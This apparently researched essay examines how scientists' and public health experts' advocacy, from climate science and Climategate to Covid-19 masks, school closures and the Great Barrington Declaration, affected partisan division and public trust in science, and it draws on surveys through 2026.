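*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, finds the causal argument weak. The reviewer objects that Heninger documents what Clinton and Gore did but says little about what the environmental movement itself chose to do, and offers little evidence that Republicans would have responded if environmentalists had approached them. The reviewer suggests that a clash was inevitable once climate policy threatened the profits of an industry powerful enough to win a party's support. The other countries in Pew's survey are evidence against this, since Britain also produced oil and its voters did not divide. But they don't show that American environmentalists could have avoided the clash by choosing different allies.

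### The campaign of doubt

Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks, some with industry money, published reports arguing that the science was uncertain and that action would damage the economy. The Marshall Institute published the first in 1991, but such reports became common only in 1996 and 1997, shortly before the parties moved apart in Krosnick's surveys.

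They only had to make experts seem divided, not win a scientific argument, and Congress and the press helped. After Republicans took control of Congress in the 1994 elections, committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists to testify. Reporters who wanted to be fair quoted one sceptic and one mainstream scientist.

The sociologist Justin Farrell (2016) analysed about 40,000 texts that 164 climate-sceptic organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. He found that organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have published the themes that divided opinion. The study links funding to what the organisations published, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds as a result.

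Dunlap and colleagues think the campaign's second peak came in 2009, when Barack Obama had just taken office and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. Americans for Prosperity and other groups connected to the Tea Party turned general anger at government into opposition to the climate bill. The share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% in 2008 to 52% in 2010, although scientists had not come to disagree about it. A campaign to persuade people that experts disagree would probably cause a drop like this.

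The gap between the parties also widened between 2001 and 2008, when the coalition had disbanded and the leading newspapers were ceasing to treat the basic science as disputed. By then, Republican politicians and commentators were repeating the doubts themselves. The industry campaign may have reached voters through these politicians, so evidence for elite cues is not evidence against the campaign's influence. Merkley and Stecula's results do suggest that the campaign was not the only cause, since Democrats' statements would have put off some Republicans whatever the industry said.

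### The scientists' own part

Hansen's kind of advocacy does not seem to have divided the public. If it had, the division should have appeared soon after his 1988 testimony, but in November 1997 Republicans and Democrats still differed by only 4 percentage points on whether warming had begun. Scientists in Europe and East Asia also called for cuts in emissions, and voters in several of those countries never divided along party lines.

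Statistical studies of American opinion support the same conclusion. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) found that elite cues and the state of the economy had the most influence on public concern between 2002 and 2010, while efforts to inform the public about climate science had a minimal effect. A follow-up covering 2001 to 2013, *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017), found that scientific information had no effect. Weather affected concern only in the later analysis. Both studies measured concern among Americans in general, so they could have missed opposite effects on the two parties' voters. They also measured the spread of scientific information, not scientists' calls for a carbon tax or endorsements of candidates.

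Scientists may have contributed indirectly to the partisan divide. Those who wanted action worked with the politicians who offered them hearings, and the most eager of these politicians were Democrats with aims of their own. Scientists who testified at their invitation could not control what they said. Senator Wirth, who had arranged Hansen's testimony, said that energy conservation would be the right policy even if the theory of global warming turned out to be wrong. That may have been true, but it gave conservatives a reason to suspect that Democrats were using the science to justify what they already wanted.

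Which policy scientists recommended may also have mattered more than whether they recommended one. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) showed Americans the same scientific forecast of warming with different remedies attached. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% did when it was a free-market policy. In most climate debates, scientists and politicians discussed taxes, limits and treaties, so conservatives who opposed these remedies had a motive to reject the forecast, even from a scientist who never mentioned them.

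Scientists' advocacy is thus the weakest of the three explanations for the division, though nobody has tested it as directly as the other two. There is no long-run data on how often climate scientists campaigned or for whom.

### The emails and the glacier error

In November 2009 somebody hacked into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than a thousand emails from its Climatic Research Unit. In the most quoted one, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in certain tree-ring records, which stop following measured temperatures after about 1960. Jones had joined thermometer readings to them in a graph for the cover of a 1999 report. Other emails were harder to explain away, because in them Jones asked colleagues to delete messages about an IPCC report and talked of keeping two papers he disliked out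 of it.

Besides the usual opponents of climate science, the unit's critics included environmentalists, scientists from other fields, the editor of The Lancet and the British government's chief scientific adviser, according to Raman and Pearce's *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (2020).

A committee of the House of Commons and two panels appointed by the university examined the affair in 2010. None found that the scientists had fabricated or manipulated data. The most thorough inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, said their honesty and rigour were not in doubt. But it criticised the unit for a persistent lack of openness and called the 1999 graph misleading, because Jones had not explained how he made it. Britain's information regulator said the university had mishandled requests for data, but that it was too late to prosecute anyone. Pennsylvania State University cleared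 Michael Mann, an American who had written some of the emails, of research misconduct.

While these inquiries were starting, journalists and glaciologists exposed an error in the IPCC's 2007 report, which had said that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* describes the passage as unsupported. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, had recently dismissed as "voodoo science" an Indian government paper that questioned how fast the glaciers were melting. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. A Dutch government agency then checked the regional chapters and found other mistakes, but none that undermined the main conclusions. A review by the world's science academies led the IPCC to tighten its procedures.

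Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues surveyed Americans in December 2009 and January 2010 for *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013). They concluded that the Climategate emails had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject. The survey relied partly on people's own accounts of how the story had affected them, and people who already distrusted climate scientists could easily have blamed the emails.

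Krosnick doubted that public opinion had changed much. Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact* quotes him saying soon after the affair that scientists were overreacting. His latest survey predated the emails, so he was reasoning from how slowly American opinion usually moves. When he surveyed again in June 2010, trust in environmental scientists had not fallen since 2008. Only 9% of respondents both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

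The emails also can't explain most of the decline in Gallup's polls, because it came before the hack. The share of Americans who thought warming had begun fell from 61% in March 2008 to 50% in March 2010, but it had already dropped to 53% by March 2009, eight months before the hack. Among Republicans, the share fell 13 points over the two years, 10 of them by March 2009. Leiserowitz and colleagues themselves considered the recession, the new administration and Congress, dwindling news coverage and an unusual winter as other possible causes.

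Public belief in warming recovered within a few years. By 2016, 59% of Americans again thought warming had begun, and a record 65% blamed human activity. These questions didn't measure opinion of the scientists themselves, which may have stayed lower among some conservatives. The scientists also kept most of their access. Jones stepped aside during the inquiries, then returned to a research post at the unit, and governments kept commissioning IPCC reports. The House of Representatives, under Republican control from 2011, voted to stop American funding for the panel, but by then climate scientists' access in Washington already depended on which party was in power.

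### Why ozone went differently

Atmospheric scientists had successfully called for regulation before. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They publicly urged a ban. The chemical industry disputed the science, but Congress restricted the use of CFCs in spray cans in 1977, according to AIP.

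In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) again denied responsibility, and Reagan's officials at first took their side. Two years later the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut CFC production. Reagan called it a monumental achievement, and the Senate approved it unanimously.

So scientists were able to campaign for a costly regulation, against an industry and a conservative administration, without turning their findings into a party question. Several differences between the two cases could explain this, but comparing only two cases can't cleanly separate the effects of those differences.

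Fast evidence can't have been essential to the ozone agreement, though it is the most often mentioned explanation. Governments negotiated most of the Montreal Protocol while the science was still in dispute, and signed it in September 1987, just as aircraft measurements over Antarctica were settling the cause of the ozone hole. The evidence did come faster for ozone than for climate. Within two years of the hole's discovery, AIP notes, experts were convinced that CFCs were to blame, and television could show the damage on a coloured map. The IPCC did not call human activity the very likely cause of recent warming until 2007, which gave opponents almost two decades to organise.

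Cost and the industry's position probably mattered more. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could expect to sell their replacements. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. Reagan's economic advisers found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer far exceeded the cost of switching. Republican politicians had little to gain from doubting the ozone science because no rich industry needed it to be wrong. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and a coal company had no substitute to sell.

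The ozone treaty also came before American politics became so divided, but so did Hansen's testimony and the Rio convention. Republicans also supported the convention, which set no binding limits on emissions. Their support fell away in the following years, as Democrats proposed an energy tax and then a treaty with binding limits, and the policies that followed from the science began to cost money.

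## Epidemiologists: value judgements presented as science

Few people noticed any burden from the ozone treaty, but the measures that epidemiologists recommended against Covid-19 in the spring of 2020 affected almost everyone. Governments closed schools, shops and churches and kept families from visiting dying relatives. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure might prevent, but they had no special knowledge of whether that was worth the lessons children would miss. Officials often spoke as if both answers were scientific.

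Epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread and what causes them, had earned its authority over decades. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely to be smokers than other patients were. They then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer far more often. Tobacco companies disputed the finding, but the US Surgeon General accepted it in 1964. Health workers led by the World Health Organization also fought smallpox by finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

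Many people in public health regard campaigning as part of the job. In *Can Public Health Scientists and Stakeholders Perform Their Professional Duties Effectively*, Goldberg points out that the field grew out of social reform, and that Jacob Riis's photographs of New York tenements pushed the city to act in the 1890s. He accepts that research designed to reach a predetermined conclusion is bad research. During the pandemic, though, much of the trouble came from how officials and scientists described the evidence to the public.

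### Masks

On 27 February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, said on Twitter that it did not recommend masks against the new virus. Two days later the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying them. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" for the general public, and that health workers would be at risk if they could not get them. On 3 April the CDC changed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings for everyone.

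The early advice mixed a claim about evidence with a decision about who should get scarce supplies. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic* (Ramjee, Pollack et al., 2023) reports that CDC officials thought discouraging masks might prevent hoarding and save hospital-grade ones for health workers. Officials could have defended this sensible priority openly by saying that masks might help a little but nurses needed them more. Adams's version left people wondering why masks would protect nurses but not shoppers.

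Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the government's best-known adviser, defended the early advice that summer. He said, correctly, that masks had been scarce and that officials had not yet known how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Most experts before the pandemic had also thought that cloth masks did little against respiratory viruses.

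The later enthusiasm for masks may also have gone beyond the evidence. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* argues that experts changed their minds in early 2020 without any new high-quality evidence. Rochelle Walensky, who became the CDC's director in 2021, later explained the lack of American trials by saying that experts no longer thought the question was open. A Danish trial was inconclusive. In a very large trial in Bangladesh, villages where researchers promoted surgical masks had about 11% fewer symptomatic infections, but the benefit of cloth masks was unclear.

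Two studies looked at how people reacted online to the change in advice. Ramjee and colleagues counted words associated with trust in 1.1 million American tweets about masks. These words had been growing more common before 3 April, and the trend turned down afterwards. In *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, a study of comments on the CDC's Facebook page, 7% of posts expressed fury that the agency had contradicted itself. One user wrote that the early advice had raised "red flags" and prompted them to start wearing a mask. Neither study measured trust in the CDC. People can use fewer words associated with trust without having lost faith in anyone, and those who comment on an agency's page are not typical of the public.

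### Fauci's herd immunity figures

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that outbreaks shrink. In the simplest model, the share required depends only on R, the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune:

*share who must be immune = 1 − 1/R*

If R is 3, two thirds of people must be immune for each case to lead to only one more. In the autumn of 2020, PolitiFact reported that scientists estimated this threshold at 50% to 70% for Covid-19, which corresponds to an R between 2 and about 3.3.

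Fauci at first put the herd immunity threshold at 60% to 70%. Late in the year he raised it to 70% to 75%, and in December he went as high as 85%. He told The New York Times that he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. By his account, he was saying 70% to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, and he went higher when that share rose.

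A higher figure was scientifically defensible, since an R of 5 gives a herd immunity threshold of 80% and a more contagious variant had just appeared in Britain. A few days later Fauci denied having deliberately moved the goalposts and called his earlier figures "guestimates", according to KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*. That would have been a complete defence if he had not mentioned the polls. Once he had, nobody could tell how much of the rise from 70% to 85% reflected evidence. Crawford and Sobel's official has the same difficulty with exact figures.

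Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed trust in Fauci or people's willingness to be vaccinated.

### The letter on the protests

On 30 April 2020 protesters entered Michigan's state capitol to oppose stay-at-home orders, many of them armed and unmasked. Public health experts condemned them. A month later, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, far larger crowds protested against racism across the United States. Doctors and students at the University of Washington wrote an open letter supporting the protests, and by 4 June it had 1,288 signatures, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW doctors, students tackle the other pandemic*. Some of the signers were "community stakeholders" rather than health professionals.

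The signers called white supremacy a lethal public health issue that predated Covid-19 and contributed to it. They wrote that they did not condemn the gatherings "as risky for Covid-19 transmission". Common Dreams' *Corporate Media Team With Trump to Disparage Public Health Experts* (2020) quotes this passage and defends the letter. The signers added that they did not take a permissive stance on all gatherings, and in particular not on protests against stay-at-home orders.

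The letter was more careful than its critics often suggest. According to a Gigafact fact-check, the signers did not argue that the risks were minimal. They gave advice on protesting more safely, and they asked police to wear masks and not to use tear gas, which makes people cough. There was also a medical reason to treat the two protests differently, because the Michigan crowd had gone indoors without masks, and evidence was already growing that the virus spread less easily outdoors. Black Americans were dying of Covid-19 at a much higher rate than white Americans, so racism had some bearing on the disease.

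But the signers justified their exception by the importance of the cause, not by masks or fresh air, and an infectious disease specialist has no special authority to say that a march against racism matters more than a funeral or a protest by people who have lost their businesses. The Intercept (2020) called the experts' reversal stark and damaging to trust in their apolitical expertise. Axios' *Scientists caught between pandemic and protests* (2020) warned that people might disregard experts' advice if the pandemic later required a stricter lockdown.

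The marches do not seem to have caused the surge that some people feared. In a research summary published by the Cato Institute, Dhaval Dave and colleagues found no sign that the marches sped up case growth in the following weeks, partly because other residents stayed home more. The signers could not have known this in June. No study appears to have isolated the letter's effect on trust or compliance, so the predictions of lasting harm remain plausible but untested.

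### School closures

Closing schools in March 2020 was a reasonable precaution, since children spread influenza easily and nobody yet knew whether they spread the new virus the same way. By the summer there was better evidence from Denmark, which had reopened its primary schools in April, and from Sweden, which had never closed schools for children under 16.

Two Swedish studies published in early 2021 gave officials elsewhere evidence on the risks of keeping schools open. Jonas Ludvigsson and colleagues found that none of the country's 1.95 million children aged 1 to 16 died of Covid-19 in spring 2020, and that 15 needed intensive care. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues found that teachers whose schools stayed open were about twice as likely to catch the virus as those teaching older pupils online. Parents' risk rose only slightly. Neither study could establish how much extra risk teachers should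 accept so that children could go to school.

In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics strongly recommended that schools aim to have pupils back in classrooms that autumn. Early in July Donald Trump demanded that schools reopen and threatened their funding. Days later the academy issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions and an association of school superintendents. They still favoured reopening, but proposed leaving it to "health experts to tell us when the time is best". This would have given health experts a decision that also depended on education, parents' jobs and teachers' safety.

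The CDC again blurred the line between science and value judgements in its February 2021 guidance on schools. Walensky assured reporters that the guidance was free of political meddling. Emails released that spring showed that the agency had adopted wording suggested by a union, the American Federation of Teachers. The CDC replied that it routinely consulted the groups its advice affected. Consulting teachers about their own safety was proper, but it made the guidance partly the result of negotiation, and parents' groups that wanted schools open could fairly ask who had represented them.

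School closures did lasting harm to some pupils. Dan Goldhaber and colleagues estimated that children in high-poverty schools that taught remotely for most of the 2020–21 school year fell about half a year behind in mathematics. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health during the pandemic, conceded in 2023 that public health officials had tended to "attach infinite value to stopping the disease" and none to the disruption of people's lives.

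Epidemiologists did not make most of the decisions about closing schools. Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that local partisanship and the strength of teachers' unions predicted which American school districts reopened in autumn 2020 better than local infection rates did. Thomas Dee and colleagues estimated that teaching only remotely reduced a district's enrolment by an extra 1.1% that autumn. This measures parents' dissatisfaction with schools, but there seems to be no comparable estimate of how closures affected trust in epidemiologists.

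### Treating dissent as illegitimate

In October 2020 three epidemiologists and public health researchers, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They said Covid-19 was more than a thousand times as deadly to the old and infirm as to the young. They argued that governments should therefore concentrate on protecting vulnerable people and let everyone else live normally and build immunity through infection. They wrote the declaration at a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank.

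Ten days later, 80 researchers replied in The Lancet with a letter known as the John Snow Memorandum. They had strong scientific objections. Many old people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who do, so governments could not easily separate the vulnerable from everyone else. Nobody knew how long immunity would last. Vaccine trials were well advanced, so an infection postponed for a few months might never happen.

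The disagreement was also about values, because the declaration gave more weight to the harms of restrictions and the memorandum to deaths from the virus. The memorandum nonetheless appeared under the title "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic". John Ioannidis later compared the leading signers of the two documents and found many highly cited scientists on both sides, though the memorandum's signers had far larger Twitter followings. Ioannidis was a critic of lockdowns, and citations don't show who was right, but his finding makes it hard to describe the declaration's signers as outsiders.

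Collins wrote privately to Fauci that the declaration came from "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. After the email became public in 2021, he stood by his criticism of the plan, which he thought would have killed a great many people. That is a good reason to rebut the plan, but it does not justify telling the public that serious researchers all agreed.

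A similar problem arose over the origin of the virus. In *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, published in Nature Medicine in March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Andersen had told his co-authors in early February that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely", according to messages that a congressional committee released in 2023. Fauci and Collins had joined a call with several of the five at the start of February, and Fauci later cited the paper at a White House briefing.

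The authors answered that they had changed their minds as evidence came in, including a coronavirus from pangolins that shared a key feature with the new one. Scientists should change their minds in that way, but some of the messages showed that the authors still had doubts after they had drafted the paper, and readers saw only the confident conclusion. Federal reviews have still not settled where the virus came from, according to Popli (2026), in *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID*, and there is no evidence that anyone engineered it and let it escape. So the paper's main conclusion may be right even though its authors overstated how sure they could be.

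No published study seems to have measured how either affair changed public trust.

### Admitting doubt and changing advice

Experiments suggest that officials who hide uncertainty often overestimate how much admitting it would reduce people's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, with 5,780 participants in all, in which people read figures with or without a statement of the figures' uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly. A vague remark that the true number could be higher or lower reduced it more.

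Overconfidence damages trust when the facts change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed British adults either a confident government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine or one that acknowledged uncertainty, then gave them information that contradicted it. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who read the confident version. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) found that playing down the uncertainty in Covid-19 forecasts could raise public support at first, but that later reversals could wipe out the gain or even reduce trust in science. The possible early gain tempts officials who need immediate cooperation to sound certain.

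Warning people that guidance may change seems to limit the harm when it does. Jeremy Gretton and colleagues (2021) found that reminding people how Covid-19 guidance had changed lowered their opinion of health authorities and made them less willing to follow advice. In a second experiment with 1,399 people, this effect disappeared when participants first read a short warning that guidance would probably change as scientists learned more. If the result holds outside an experiment, adding one sentence to the guidance in February 2020 might have made the reversal on masks much less harmful.

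The evidence on admitting values is less encouraging. *Public Health and Risk Communication During COVID-19* recommends that authorities state what they don't know and which value judgements lie behind a policy. But Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) found that disclosing values tended to lower environmental scientists' credibility. The effect depended on whether readers shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. An official who says "we put hospital workers first" may immediately lose credibility with some listeners, so whether to say it depends partly on what happens when people discover the judgement for themselves.

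Governments may also gain less than they expect from putting an expert body's name on a policy. *Covid-19 has been a double-edged sword for experts*, published in The Loop, describes a May 2020 survey that asked people in Germany and Britain about lockdowns and varied which public body endorsed them. On average the endorsements did not raise support, and may have lowered it slightly.

### How Germany and Sweden divided the work

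In Germany, elected politicians took responsibility for the decisions and spoke openly about how little they knew. Jens Spahn, the health minister, told parliament in April 2020 that in a few months people would probably have much to forgive one another. Christian Drosten, the country's best-known virologist, repeatedly said that his role was to explain the science and that politicians had to decide. *National health governance, science and the media*, a comparison of Germany, Sweden and Britain, concludes that admitting uncertainty made it much easier for German leaders to adapt their message later.

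Sweden left far more of the decision to its experts. Swedish law limits how far ministers may direct government agencies, and ministers largely followed the Public Health Agency, whose chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the face of the national strategy. The agency said it based its recommendations on evidence, but critics disputed this. Many Swedes thought talking about uncertainty would frighten people. An official commission later concluded that the government should have shown clearer leadership.

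People in all three countries rated their government's handling of the pandemic lower in the second wave than in the first. The average rating fell by 0.73 points in Britain, 0.36 in Germany and 0.14 in Sweden. Germany's rating fell less than Britain's, which fits the idea that candour preserves confidence. Sweden's result doesn't fit, because its officials admitted the least doubt and its rating fell the least. The survey also asked about governments, not scientists, and the three countries had different restrictions and death rates. The German approach made clear whom voters should blame, which may protect advisers even if it doesn't make a government more popular.

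### What happened to the health agencies

Many American voters blamed Fauci, an unelected adviser to two presidents during the pandemic. After Trump returned to power in January 2025, he put several critics of the pandemic response in charge of the agencies they had criticised. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for two decades, became Health Secretary. Marty Makary, a surgeon who had opposed school closures, became head of the Food and Drug Administration. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH, Collins's old post, and by July 2026 was also acting director of the CDC. The administration has since chosen Erica Schwartz to lead the CDC, according to CIDRAP's *New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work*.

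In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which had advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964. He said a clean sweep would restore public confidence. The committee's recommendations affect which vaccines insurers pay for, and it decides which ones a federal programme buys for poorer children. Kulldorff chaired the replacement panel for its first months. In September the panel advised against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*).

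The government then overhauled the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026. Medical societies had sued, and in March a federal court blocked the new schedule and the changes to the committee's membership. In June, Kennedy's department issued a charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. Critics feared that he could use the charter to restrict access further, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

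The committee had stopped working by the autumn. Stobbe (2026) wrote in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that federal decisions on vaccines had come to a halt. Walensky told a conference that the committee could not meet under the court order, which left nobody to decide matters such as whether to change measles vaccination during the current outbreak. Professional societies have published their own schedules, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this "a Band-Aid" in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

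Trump added to the uncertainty on 10 August by signing an order that called for spacing out childhood vaccines and splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three separate shots. These are not available in the United States (Swenson and Binkley, 2026, *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines*). States decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have, and the order urges them to loosen their rules (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*).

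Public attacks on individuals continued alongside these changes. In August 2025 a gunman who reportedly believed that a Covid-19 vaccine had injured him fired on the CDC's campus in Atlanta and killed a police officer (Bragman, 2025, *NIH Director Spreads Vaccine Misinformation One Day After CDC Shooting*). In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul, who had repeatedly called for Fauci's imprisonment, summoned him to a hearing and released about 1,100 pages of Fauci's pandemic diary. Joe Biden had pardoned Fauci in advance, but the pardon would not cover new false statements, and Fauci used his constitutional right not to answer. The next week a Senate committee voted to hold him in contempt (Boggs, 2026, *Senate committee votes to hold Dr. Fauci in contempt of Congress*).

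David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty in August to conspiring to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). Congressional investigators had earlier published emails in which Morens described how to keep messages out of reach of public records requests.

### What the experts' conduct explains

The response to the Great Barrington Declaration probably helped Bhattacharya's career in government. Collins's email gave him proof that senior officials had tried to discredit him, and won him more sympathy from people who already resented the restrictions. Politicians who distrusted the field saw its rejection of him as a qualification.

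The experts' conduct explains much less about vaccine policy. Kennedy had opposed childhood vaccines long before the pandemic, and Trump had linked them to autism in a 2015 presidential debate. The dismissed committee had recommended Covid-19 vaccines for children, which many critics resented, but it was not responsible for the advice on masks, the letter about the protests or the school closures. Its members lost their access to government, much like the members of Nixon's science committee who had not dissented. Nixon, however, was reacting to dissent by other members of that same committee.

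The partisan divide over the virus began before the experts' later mistakes. Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in late March 2020, before the CDC changed its advice on masks. Democrats were already washing their hands more, avoiding contact more and worrying more than Republicans. Trump had spent weeks playing down the danger, so cues from political leaders are a likelier cause of this early gap than anything epidemiologists had done. The protest letter and Nature's endorsement of Biden came months later, so they can at most have widened the divide.

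Some of the anger was about the restrictions themselves. In *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials*, Topazian, McGinty and colleagues (2022) found that the share of Americans who thought business closures justified harassing health officials rose from 20% in November 2020 to 25% the following summer, while the share who thought closures justified threatening them rose from 15% to 21%. Negative views also grew among the people who trusted science most, so distrust of science cannot fully explain the hostility. Closures would have hurt business owners no matter how honestly officials had explained them.

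Bhattacharya blames the pandemic response for the fall in trust. He told Congress in March 2026 that people had sensed that science "wasn't working for people". In September he proposed changes to how the NIH funds research, which Etzel (2026), in *NIH director proposes overhaul of research to boost public trust*, describes as an effort to rebuild trust. 27 UNIHTED (2026), a group of current and recent NIH staff, replies in *Declining Trust in NIH* that he helped cause the fall by spreading disinformation. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, and both explanations could be partly true.

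A rough comparison with Britain suggests that similar mistakes did not have to end in the experts' removal. British officials also discouraged public mask-wearing in March 2020, closed schools and defended their decisions as following the science. Yet the chief medical and scientific advisers kept their posts through the pandemic, and no later government replaced the country's vaccine committee with critics. In the United States, by contrast, a party leader had clashed publicly with his own health advisers, and an established opponent of vaccines was ready to take over their department.

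## How much trust has been lost, and how much of the loss advocacy caused

Bhattacharya and his critics at the NIH disagree about who damaged trust in science, but both assume the damage was serious. American surveys show a loss of trust since 2020, but most people still trust scientists, and nearly all of the loss is on one side of politics.

*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025, in which 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest. That was down from 87% in April 2020 but slightly above the low of 73% in 2023. Americans had about as much confidence in scientists as in the military, and more than in journalists, business leaders or elected officials.

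The share of Democrats with confidence in scientists stayed between 86% and 91% throughout. The share of Republicans was 82% in January 2019, 85% in April 2020, 77% in November 2020 and 63% in December 2021. It has changed little since then and is now 65%.

In the same survey, 76% of Republicans called government investment in science worthwhile, although 54% also thought private investment would produce enough progress without it. National support for this spending has risen six points since 2023, mainly because Republican support grew. People can evidently lose confidence in scientists and still accept that the public should fund their work.

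### Trust in other countries

The largest international survey is the Global Monitor, for which the British health foundation Wellcome (2026) questioned more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. In the 108 countries that took part in all three surveys, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, then fell to 72% in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds*. The share with little or no trust was 13% in both earlier surveys and 19% in 2025.

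The size of the loss depends heavily on the starting year, because trust rose in many countries early in the pandemic. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* reports that 43% of people trusted scientists "a lot" in 2020 and 32% did in 2025. The figure was 34% in 2018, so most of the drop since 2020 reversed a temporary rise.

Americans were unusually positive about science in the Wellcome survey. Salisbury's *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* reports that about 52% of them trusted science a lot, compared with 26% of people overall. The share of Americans who think science benefits most people in their country has risen from 48% in 2018 to 57% now, while the global share has fallen. These results are compatible with Pew's, because Pew asked a different question, whether scientists act in the public's interest. Someone may think science produces good medicines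 and still doubt the scientists who advise the government. Americans were also deeply divided by religion. Religious Americans were 24 points less likely than non-religious ones to say science benefits most people, whereas the average gap in rich countries was 5 points.

The 68-country study by Cologna and colleagues found an average trust score of 3.62 out of 5 in 2022 and 2023. ScienceBlog's *Global trust in science soars post pandemic* reports that 83% of participants wanted scientists to communicate with the public, though a single survey can't show that trust rose. A smaller majority, 52%, wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought they should not advocate specific policies. These answers are encouraging for scientists who want to campaign, but the questions were general. People who support advocacy by scientists in general may still react badly to a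 scientist who advocates a policy they oppose.

### Whose side scientists seem to be on

British surveys give more detail about which scientists people trust. *Trust in scientists* (2026), by Duffy, Cohen and Morini of King's College London, used a May 2026 survey in which 4,262 British adults rated their trust from 0 to 10. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) gives the shares who chose 7 or more, which the study counted as high trust.

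| Scientists | Share of the public with high trust |
|---|---|
| Scientists in general | 63% |
| Climate scientists | 54% |
| Scientists working in government | 42% |
| Scientists working in private companies | 34% |

Climate scientists have campaigned more visibly than most, and their trust figure is 9 points below that for scientists in general. The gap is much larger for scientists who work for a government or a company. Many people seem to worry about who pays for research, since 46% thought scientists would not publish results their funders disliked. Fewer, 28%, thought scientists ignored evidence that contradicted their work.

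Duffy and colleagues found that trust depended less on whether people saw scientists as expert than on whether they felt scientists were "on the side of people like them". Only 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, felt this, compared with 50% of Conservatives, 60% of Labour supporters and 71% of Greens, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’*. Gligorić and colleagues had similarly found that Americans' trust in scientists followed perceived morality more closely than perceived competence. But a survey can't establish whether the distrust or the feeling came first, and people who distrust scientists for some other reason may conclude that scientists are not on their side.

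The same caution applies to the survey's most direct evidence about advocacy. Among people with low trust, 40% agreed that scientists "care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress", compared with about 10% of those with high trust. Perceived activism may have caused their distrust, or they may have used it to justify distrust they already felt. A separate British report found that scientists' outlook leans to the left of the public's, according to Wellcome, which commissioned it. Some conservatives could notice that difference and feel that scientists were not on their side, even if no scientist ever campaigned.

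### Conservatives before the pandemic

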